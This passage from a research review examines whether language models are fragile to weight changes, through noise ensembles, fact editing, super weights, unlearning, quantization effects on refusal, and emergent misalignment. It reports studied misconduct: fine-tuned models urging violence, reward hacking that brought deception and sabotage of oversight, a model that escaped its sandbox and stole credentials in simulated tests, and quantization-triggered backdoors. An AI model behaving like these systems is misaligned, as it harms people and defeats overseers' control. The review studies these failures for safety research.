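Here ℓ is the list of scores for every token in the vocabulary. Variant i's random list, ε_i, stays the same at every step and for every question, so each variant has a fixed, arbitrary preference for some tokens over others. Selection and voting worked as before. With 1,000 variants, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the noise was added to the weights instead.

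The two methods come out closer with 5,000 variants and Gan and Isola's own code. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Original model | Noise in weights | Bias on outputs | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Programming | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
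| Chemistry | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

The last column shows the results of taking the most common of 50 answers sampled from the original model. This vote accounts for most of the gain on every task except chemistry. Selection matters more in weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are less reliable. Across four models and seven tasks, adding noise to the weights and adding bias to the outputs gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 comparisons, and each was better in three of the other six.

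Individual specialists also gained less on new questions. The best noisy copy of OLMo gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used to select it but only 2.4 on held-out ones. Luck could produce a gap like this. If 5,000 equally good copies each answered 200 questions, and their scores varied only by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 11 points above the average.

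The thicket account still has some support. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and thickets grow denser with model size. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search on GSM8K, they found, for 12 of 18 models, copies that still beat the original on new questions. Useful specialists probably exist near the original weights, but most of the reported gain does not depend on them.

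A test of proportionality by Dufour and colleagues is more telling for the criticality hypothesis. They used the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights to predict which tokens would change under noise. This linear prediction reproduced 89.7% of the changes at a noise level of 0.001, 97.5% at a quarter of that level, and only 25.3% at six times that level. The noise that creates thickets therefore acts mostly through proportional responses. This doesn't rule out criticality, since a finite network can respond proportionally even at the edge of chaos, but the results show no sign that noise of this size crosses a threshold. The test compares single tokens after a fixed text, so it doesn't measure how small differences build up during generation.

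### Editing a single fact

Unlike random noise, model editing is meant to change one fact and nothing else. ROME (Meng et al., 2022) treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the input to W when the model processes the end of a subject's name, such as "Vanderbilt University". The block then adds the value Wk to the residual stream.

ROME first computes the subject's key, k*, averaged over several texts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix so that k* returns v*:

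W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. This rank-one change stores the new value while changing the values of ordinary keys as little as possible, as measured by the average squared change.

The formula also predicts the side effects. The value for any other key k changes by s(k)(v* − Wk*), where

s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

This number measures the overlap between the two keys. It is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key with no overlap. Its mean square over ordinary text is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which for a typical subject is about one divided by the number of entries in the key. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so the root-mean-square overlap is about 1/80, and a typical edit adds about that fraction of its intended change to the value for an average word. The value for a closely related subject may change far more.

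Researchers usually check how far an edit's effects spread by measuring locality, the share of sampled unrelated questions that the edited model answers as before. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score can miss a model's total failure. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, which reassigned an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft, locality was a perfect 1. But perplexity had risen from 68 to 6,275, and accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense was 54.6%, close to guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored 0 for locality although perplexity and accuracy had hardly changed.

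Yang and colleagues therefore counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. They applied each false fact in a standard collection to a fresh copy of the model. Single ROME edits caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7B, fewer than 1% of the edits. In the two GPT models, the subjects of most of these edits were single common words at the start of the prompt.

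These results concern an early method and models that are now old, but they remain a well-known example of edits with enormous effects. The edits were low in rank and narrow in aim, but their weight changes were not small. Yang and colleagues compared the most damaging edit to Llama2-7B with a harmless one and found that the damaging edit had changed the weights far more. That is a single pair, but it agrees with the China edit by Benz and colleagues, whose weight change was also far outside the harmless range.

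A possible cause is a mismatch between keys. A word that opens the prompt has no text before it, so its key may differ greatly from its average key over texts where other words precede it. If a program uses both keys in the formula, the denominator becomes the overlap between them. When that overlap is close to zero, the change to the weights becomes very large.

Making 107 ordinary edits in succession with ROME raised the perplexity of Llama2-7B only from 37.25 to 37.5, whereas 107 ROME edits from the set that had caused collapses raised it to about 119 billion. Two other editing methods, one based on fine-tuning and one that uses a second network to predict weight changes, ruined the model with either set. The way an editing method changes the weights evidently matters a great deal, and these results hardly suggest that the model is so fragile that any small change would disrupt it.

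### One indispensable weight

The Mistral-7B collapse that Subramanian and colleagues reported is a harder case, because the change was small. Setting one weight to zero moves the model a distance equal to the size of that weight, and even a weight of 1 would be large for such a model. Noise of 0.001 in every weight moves a model of similar size about 85 units. Yet in tests by Dufour and colleagues, random noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on Countdown, slightly above the original's 67.7%.

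Researchers call a weight like the one in Mistral-7B a super weight. It shows that a model can be extremely sensitive in one place, because almost everything the model does depends on that weight. Sensitivity near a critical point is different because it is collective. A magnet near its critical temperature responds strongly because many atoms influence one another, and removing any one of them makes hardly any difference.

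A bottleneck would produce this pattern. Super weights generate unusually large activations, and residual connections can carry such an activation to all later layers. Removing the weight takes away a signal that those layers came to depend on during training. This small change to the weights therefore causes a large change in the activations by the next layer.

An extreme outlier could still fit the criticality hypothesis, because critical systems produce effects of every size, including a few enormous ones. One could test this by zeroing many weights one at a time and plotting the size of each effect. In a critical system, the effects should range continuously from small to large, roughly following a power law, whereas a bottleneck should leave a wide gap between a few indispensable weights and the rest. As with neuronal avalanches, a power law alone would not prove criticality, but a clear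 gap would count against it.

### How damage spreads to related knowledge

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far damage spreads when researchers try to make a model forget something. They started with 584 topics drawn from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For each topic they retrieved up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles, ordered by how closely their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) matched the topic's. A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions about the articles, 352,961 in total. The ripple effect at distance x is

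R(x) = average of [A(c′) − A′(c′)] over topics c′ at distance x from the target,

where A and A′ are the model's accuracy before and after unlearning.

The distances are only roughly meaningful. The closest articles to the 2001 anthrax attacks include those on anthrax weaponisation and the anthrax bacterium, but the seventh closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about the colour orange. Human judges agreed with the ordering 85–97% of the time when one article was close to the topic and the other distant.

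Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight did the most damage near the target topic, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. The recovery was smooth for ELM, but TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. All eight did some damage even on topics far from the target. Earlier evaluations missed much of this because they compared accuracy on the forgotten material only with accuracy on a general knowledge test.

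Damage that persists at long range might suggest criticality. At the critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model, the correlation between two atoms a distance r apart falls as r^(−1/4), so at 100 atoms it is still 32% as strong as between neighbours. Away from the critical temperature, it falls roughly as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length. If ξ were 10 atoms, only about 0.005% would remain at 100 atoms.

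The shape of the ripple curves cannot distinguish these cases. Rinberg and colleagues did not fit a decay law, and the result would depend on the scale chosen for semantic distance, because Wikipedia articles have no natural spacing like that of atoms in a crystal. For example, damage that follows the power law r^(−1/4) on one scale, r, follows the exponential e^(−s/4) on another, s = ln r.

Comparing models avoids this problem. A magnet's correlation length depends on how close it is to its critical point, and a weak outside field doesn't change that length. If criticality set the range of the damage, models at different distances from their critical points should have different ripple curves. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test with ELM on models from three other families, and with a method called RMU on one of them. For each method, the curves were nearly identical across models,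 but they differed between methods on the same model. The simpler explanation is that the spread of damage depends mainly on how the method changes the weights, though the models might all happen to be equally close to a critical point.

Overlap between signals could also explain the shape of the curves. In the expression ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ), the first term affects all topics equally, while the second should be largest for topics whose signals resemble those the method trained on. Together they would produce damage that falls with semantic distance but levels off above zero, at a height that depends on ΔW and therefore on the method. To test this, researchers could measure the overlap between topics' signals before unlearning and check whether it predicts the damage better than semantic distance does.

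## Does quantization alter safety behaviour because any small perturbation would?

Developers who quantize a model want its behaviour to stay the same, unlike those who edit a fact or make a model forget a topic. But rounding changes nearly every weight and sometimes changes which requests the model refuses. Quantization is therefore a natural test of premise 2. If trained models are sensitive to weight changes in general, random changes as large as the rounding error should shift refusal as rounding does.

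Quantizers round weights in small groups, because weights in different parts of a matrix differ in size. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, use the simplest method, which splits each row of a matrix into groups of 64 weights. Each group has its own step size,

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1),

where b is the number of bits, and every weight w moves to the nearest whole multiple of s. At 4 bits the denominator is 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.14, the step is 0.02, so a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04 and one of 0.008 becomes zero.

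The error from quantization is not tiny. In the two small Qwen3 models that Khan and colleagues tested, it was about 0.6% of the weights' overall size at 8 bits, 11% at 4 bits and 26% at 3 bits.

### A test with matched perturbations

Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 8-bit and 4-bit copies, and registered the main tests before collecting the data. In one setting, the models wrote their entire replies to jailbreak prompts. In the other, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. A larger language model judged the replies.

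The 8-bit copies served as a null comparison, in which little should change. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original models. Yet when Kaya supplied the opening, only 7–35% of their replies matched the original models' replies word for word, and the judged outcome changed on 3–10% of prompts. These changes in outcome went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so no model's compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 points, and every interval included zero. Even two runs of the same original model disagreed on 15–19% of prompts when it sampled its words at random.

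A changed answer to a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantization did anything. Kaya used paired tests, giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the number of changes in each direction. On 54 of 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, only the original Llama-3.2-3B complied, and on 13, only its 4-bit copy did. About 17% of outcomes changed, but the compliance rate fell by (54 − 13)/400, or 10.3 points. The 8-bit copy's rate fell by 1.3 points, which is within sampling error.

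Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way. With the opening supplied, its 4-bit copy continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models without knowing which version had produced each one. Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points by these labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The two estimates differ mainly because many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and the automated judge often did not count them. None of the three models shifted significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either.

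General damage does not explain these results. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability to predict text, yet its refusals clearly changed. The 4-bit copy's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so the model had not become better at recognising harm.

To find out what determined the direction of each shift, Kaya applied the matched perturbations (the rounding error reversed, shuffled within each group, or replaced by Gaussian noise) and also halved and doubled the real error. The compliance rates changed as follows, in percentage points:

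| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Random weight changes produced an average shift of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the actual quantization error reversed the estimated shift in both models. Neither reversed copy differs significantly from the original model, but each differs clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The direction of the shift in compliance therefore depends on the particular error, not just on the weights being disturbed.

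But this does not make rounding error special. If the response is proportional to the error, reversing any error reverses its effect, and the effects of random errors average to zero because the errors push in all directions. General sensitivity is how far a single random change moves the rate. For Llama-3.2-3B, the six random shifts have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real shift is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation is 2.1 points, not much more than sampling error alone would give, and the real shift is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Kaya notes that six draws give only a rough estimate of what random changes do.

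A single random control can mislead because results vary between draws of noise. Khan and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers particular answer letters in multiple-choice tests, regardless of what the answers say. In their smallest model, this preference rose from 0.15 to 0.53 after 4-bit rounding. One draw of Gaussian noise of equal size left it at 0.15, while another raised it to 0.37.

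### Why near ties flip

The many changed answers that cancel out have a simple explanation. Let m be the logit margin between complying and refusing, and suppose that rounding adds an error to this margin. The error varies from prompt to prompt like a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The answer flips if the error points against the margin and exceeds it, which happens with probability

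P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.25, a margin of 0.5 flips 2% of the time and a margin of 0.05 flips 42% of the time.

Adding up this probability over all prompts gives the overall flip rate. If the density of prompts near zero margin is ρ, measured as a share of all prompts per unit of margin, the flip rate is about 0.8ρσ, so it grows in proportion to the error. The compliance rate does not change if equally many prompts lie just above and just below zero. If the error also moves most margins in the same direction, the compliance rate does change, by about ρb for a common shift of b. With ρ = 0.3, σ = 0.25 and b = 0.1, about 6% of answers flip and the compliance rate moves by 3 points.

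*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the flip formula on reward models, which score answers so that a program can pick the better one. It estimated σ from half of a benchmark's comparisons and used it to predict the flip rate in the other half. In all 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantizer, the formula predicted more flips than occurred, typically by 20–45%. At least 89% of the flips had margins under 2σ. In one model, 119 of 2,985 decisions flipped, but accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38% because 60 flips made a right decision wrong and 59 made a wrong decision right.

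The formula was less reliable for chat models acting as judges. For a model with 3 billion weights, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, some at margins of 3σ to 5σ. Kaya cites a study of refusals in which Razan and Shivam found that random weight noise caused fewer flips than real 4-bit rounding. They examined only the first token of each reply, and the refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins.

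Results are similar for somewhat larger models on decision tasks. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, on choices among fixed options. Restarting the server, changing the software or processing prompts in different batches changed at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions, whereas 4-bit formats changed 3.5–5.8%. The changes were concentrated in decisions where the original model's confidence was low.

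Blagojevich and Sunderland connect this with a finding by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. Shrinking a margin cannot by itself change which option leads, but it makes the lead easier for the rest of the quantization error to overturn. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two language models that fill in many words at once, and found that 47% of choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped in one model and 51% in the other. Both rates are close to the 50% one would expect if rounding settled near ties at random.

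*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) makes the broadest comparison between quantization and random noise, covering 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. When quantization and Gaussian noise changed a model's predictions by the same amount overall, they moved the margin between the two most likely tokens about equally far. Quantization also lowered small margins about as often as it raised them.

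This is compatible with the matched-perturbation study, where noise and rounding had different effects. Felicio counted flips, which depend on σ, and errors of similar size have a similar σ. Kaya measured shifts, which depend on b, and b can differ, even in sign, between two errors of the same size.

The choice of quantization method also seems to have little effect on which inputs are most disturbed. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Within each pair, the sizes of the two methods' errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82.

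Earlier work cited by Kaya found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal, so an error that pushes the activations along this direction could move many refusal margins together. The activations of the 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B did move along it with the expected sign, but those of several copies whose behaviour had not changed moved nearly as far. Across all copies, the correlation between this movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, and only the Llama correlation was significant.

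### Why safety audits disagree

Audits disagree on whether quantized models refuse less, and by how much. One reason is that different quantizers make different rounding errors. On the jailbreak prompts, Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 10.3 points with the default 4-bit format and by 5.2 with GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values. Compliance rose by 1.0 point with AWQ, which also uses sample text, and by 2.5 with Q4_K_M, a format common on personal computers, but neither rise was significant. An audit that tests one quantized copy of each model could therefore find a change of several points in either direction even if quantization had no consistent effect.

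The small effects in some audits fit this account. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ and GPTQ raised the share of safe answers from Gemma-7B by less than a point and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.6 and 4.6 points. Repeated runs of the original Llama model had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and quantization format. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of answer quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. Q4_K_M never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. But Q4_K_M, though labelled 4-bit, used 5.0 bits per weight in the copies that Kaya made, compared with 4.5 for AWQ and GPTQ.

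The largest loss was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model quantized with GPTQ, whose quality score also rose by 8.5 points. A jump that large suggests that its answers had changed in other ways too, and that the quantized model was no longer close to the original. When Kadadekar had a second language model relabel 11,470 replies, all of the large losses remained.

The effect of quantization also depends on the type of request. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that Qwen3-4B's compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% at full precision to 53.7% at 4 bits. On a set of more plainly harmful requests, compliance rose by 4.3 points, and with AWQ it fell by 3.7 points. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, appeared to comply with 20.9 points more of the harmful requests, but the share of its replies that were repetitive and incoherent rose from 3% to 42%, so much of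 that increase may not be real compliance.

Auditors can also mistake a change in wording for a change in behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, but a keyword search detects 60% of the original model's refusals and only 50% of the quantized model's, because they are worded differently. The measured refusal rate would fall from 36% to 30%. If the search missed the same fraction of refusals in both versions, it could make a real change look smaller but could not produce a false one.

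Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated this kind of error in eight models with under 2 billion weights in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Their first keyword search missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or began after a long preamble. A corrected search found that 4-bit rounding lowered the refusal rate by an average of 4.7 percentage points. After calibration against human labels, the drop was 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The calibration assumed that replies with the same automated classification were equally likely to be harmful before and after quantization. If that likelihood were 2.6 points lower in the 4-bit copies, the rise would disappear.

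These results are consistent with a modest tendency toward compliance in very small models. Compliance or other non-refusal, as measured by the corrected keyword search, rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none, though three of the four belong to one family. Refusal of harmless requests did not change in a consistent direction. It rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

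Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that quantization systematically moves a model back toward its state before safety training. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3% on a multiple-choice safety test before safety training and 62.6% after it, and the better existing quantizers lowered the score to between 51.6% and 57.5%. However, random damage could lower the score in the same way. Simple rounding lowered it to 37.5%, well below the pretrained model's score, and also ruined the model's ability to predict text. A return to the pretrained state also fits poorly with the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which became more likely to refuse.

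### What a proportional response implies for criticality

In the matched-perturbation study, half the real quantization error produced 44% of the full behavioural shift in Qwen2.5-3B and 56% in Llama-3.2-3B. Twice the error produced about 173% in both. A magnet at its critical temperature would keep most of its response if the field were halved, and a model that crossed a boundary between phases would change little at first and then abruptly. The results resemble neither pattern, though the intervals are wide enough that the relationship between error and shift could be somewhat curved.

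These effects fit the margin formula. Halving the quantization error halves both σ and b. If the prompts' margins are spread smoothly around zero, the flip rate and the shift in compliance also halve. This requires many close decisions but doesn't require a critical point.

A system near its critical point could still respond in proportion to a perturbation, but the response should be steep, and these responses don't seem steep. The real quantization error was about 9% of the weights' size in both models, but it changed compliance by about 10 points or less, as labelled by the automated judge. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on harmless replies rose by only about 4%. However, nobody has measured the same response in a comparable model known to be far from criticality, so there is no baseline for judging steepness.

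The trend with size also gives the hypothesis little support, because larger models were less fragile, as they were under Gan and Isola's random noise. In the Qwen3 reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of decisions with margins under 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues found in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* that longer training increases the damage from low-bit rounding, but finely tuned weights could account for that.

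Sudden collapse does occur at very low precision. Felicio found that, for most models, decision flips grew roughly in proportion to the disturbance down to 4 bits and faster below that. At 2 bits, 94–100% of decisions flipped. This looks like a threshold partly because the number of bits is a poor measure of the size of the change. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes each rounding step seven times as large, according to the step-size formula.

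Refusal could also fail abruptly if its margins were all about the same size. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) makes this argument about rounding the intermediate results that a model stores while generating text. If a single layer determines refusal, the margins for different prompts are similar, so refusal fails on most of them over a narrow range of noise. When many layers contribute independently, the margins vary more and refusal weakens more gradually. How abruptly refusal fails therefore depends on how the margins are distributed, and an abrupt failure need not involve a critical point.

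The effect depends strongly on the direction of the error, which favours the explanation that particular weight directions control refusal. The evidence still supports a weaker form of general sensitivity, since some random changes moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 6 or 7 points. But general sensitivity alone cannot explain why one error raises compliance and another of the same size lowers it.

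### Has quantization caused emergent misalignment?

None of these studies shows quantization causing emergent misalignment in the strict sense. To test for that, researchers ask open-ended questions that do not request anything harmful and check whether the model gives harmful or deceptive answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, used eight such questions, sampled 30 answers to each, and had another model score the answers for alignment.

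Safety audits instead count how often a model complies with harmful requests. A quantized copy might comply with more of them and still answer ordinary questions harmlessly. The increase in deception that Agnihotri and colleagues found comes closest to showing harmful behaviour on ordinary questions, but their prompts asked the model to deceive. Kadadekar, discussing earlier work, notes that attackers can also prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after someone quantizes it. In that case, rounding exposes behaviour that the attacker had already put into the weights.

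The matched-perturbation study used models of 3 to 4 billion weights, and most of the audits covered models with fewer than 10 billion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and found almost no loss of alignment in the smallest, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. If training on insecure code barely affects the alignment of models this small, finding that rounding doesn't make them broadly misaligned would be weak evidence about much larger models.

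## What has been observed when narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment?

Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models from one with half a billion weights to GPT-4.1, using training data as different as insecure code and medical advice. The effect depends strongly on the content of the training answers and on how users in the data word their requests. Its measured size also depends a good deal on how researchers score it.

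### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues used ordinary requests for help with Python, and the answers did not mention their security flaws. According to the peer-review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers removed all comments from the code and searched it for security-related words, so that the text contained no explicit signs of bad intent. "Kill" and "exploit" never appear in the dataset, and "payload" appears five times, always as part of a function call.

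They then asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended violence as a quick way to get money, and others called for eradicating humanity. The rates of 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1 come from a set of eight questions. The researchers also wrote and preregistered 48 more questions. A referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied with results for GPT-4.1, whose rates on the same questions were much higher than GPT-4o's. They also found the effect in GPT-4o at every temperature they tried (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words).

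One control changed only the users' requests, so that they gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The answers contained the same code, but the model fine-tuned on them did not become broadly misaligned. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depends on the requests. One referee took this as evidence that fine-tuning in some sense infers the motive behind an answer and strengthens it. Another objected that the educational requests might just act as a strong benign cue.

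A second dataset consisted entirely of number sequences, with no code or advice. A language model had continued the sequences after being told to be malicious, and many of the numbers had sinister associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning on these sequences also caused misalignment. Betley and colleagues added two controls, one using numbers from a model given no special instruction and the other using numbers from a model given a similar but benign instruction. Neither caused misalignment. The effect of the sinister numbers depends on format, however. To test for it, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* specifies that the question should follow a list of numbers and an instruction to continue the list, as in the training data.

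Emergent misalignment also differs from jailbreaking. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other models to comply with harmful requests, and these behaved very differently from the models trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues found the same distinction in their misaligned models, which gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on a standard jailbreak test.

The effect also does not depend on fine-tuning undoing earlier safety training, since Betley and colleagues found it in base models, which have learned only to continue text. To get usable answers, they had these models complete a short web program containing a reply to the user. A referee objected that this format was close to the training data, but many of the replies, such as suggestions that a bored user should hurt themselves, had nothing to do with security flaws.

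### Bad advice and a single adapter

Insecure code had a weak effect on openly available models. The effect was clearest in Qwen-Coder-32B, a programming model, but only 6% of its answers were misaligned and 33% were incoherent. Turner and colleagues therefore created three datasets of harmless questions with harmful answers. One gave bad medical advice, another recommended risky investments, and the third encouraged dangerous behaviour in extreme sports. After training on these, the ordinary 32-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 18–39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. Betley and colleagues summarise this work in their replies.

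Turner and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and every dataset misaligned every model. A one-billion-weight Llama reached a misalignment rate of 9%. Rates rose weakly with model size, but Gemma models were harder to misalign at any size. The effect did not require LoRA, since fine-tuning all the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model also produced rates of up to 36%.

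They then looked for the smallest change that would cause broad misalignment. A single rank-1 adapter on one matrix in the 24th layer of the same 48-layer Qwen model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 21.5% with the financial data, 16% with the medical data and 9.5% with the sports data. More than 99.5% of the answers remained coherent. The adapter has about 19,000 trained numbers, roughly one for every 800,000 weights in the model.

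This looks like the fragility that premise 2 describes, but the adapter's effect on the weights may not have been small. LoRA multiplies the product of its two trained matrices by a fixed scaling factor. This factor was 256 in the rank-1 set-up, which Rao and colleagues reused, and about 11 for the rank-32 adapters in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The result shows that a change in one direction in one layer is enough to cause broad misalignment, but not that a small change in that direction is enough.

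*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the bad-advice experiments to eight fields, from car maintenance to mathematics. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

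Wang and colleagues found that training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. Turner and colleagues found that more blatantly bad medical advice, such as telling users to eat a rusty nail, caused more misalignment. Scoring may partly explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these.

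The proportion of bad data needed to cause misalignment also varied with its content. Betley and colleagues report that when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for medical advice but required 75% for insecure code.

### Reinforcement learning and cheating

In all these experiments, the model learned to imitate written answers. The researchers had asked another model to write them as a malicious or careless author, and the answers might carry traces of that author. Reinforcement learning removes that possibility, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned in several fields, and a version without safety training became considerably more misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that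 broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Reward hacking is a more natural case than deliberately rewarding wrong answers. The model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by tricking the program that checks its code. Wang and colleagues examined reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

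Results from the UK AI Security Institute are similarly uneven. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated an experiment by Anthropic using open models with up to 120 billion weights. In one set of runs, they first trained the models on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then on coding problems where cheating worked. In four runs, models with 7 or 32 billion weights learned to cheat. These models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.1–3.5% of the time, but the rates were 15–65% on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

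Golechha and colleagues compared these runs with otherwise identical training in which cheating was impossible. The 32-billion-weight model showed a clear overall increase in misalignment. The smaller model's increase was less certain because its comparison run had also become slightly more misaligned. In the larger model, the documents had also raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began.

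Training the largest model produced more severe misconduct in new situations, but mainly where misconduct could raise a score. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of one of Anthropic's large Opus models in 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The starting model never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving.

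### Harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning on some datasets with no harmful content also produces answers that count as misaligned. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and another on 200 correct answers to ordinary questions that each brought in a scatological theme such as manure. The share of coherent answers to the eight questions that were misaligned was 5.88% after the first dataset and 4.52% after the second. They cite a rate of 4.01% in earlier work that used deliberately insecure code.

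This is perhaps the best evidence for undirected sensitivity, since neither dataset teaches anything harmful. Gupta and colleagues caution that the result could equally reflect weakened safety training, lost ability or some association in the data. Ordinary human-written data seem less dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on such data became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned at the start.

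### How researchers score misalignment

Most studies follow the procedure of Betley and colleagues. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

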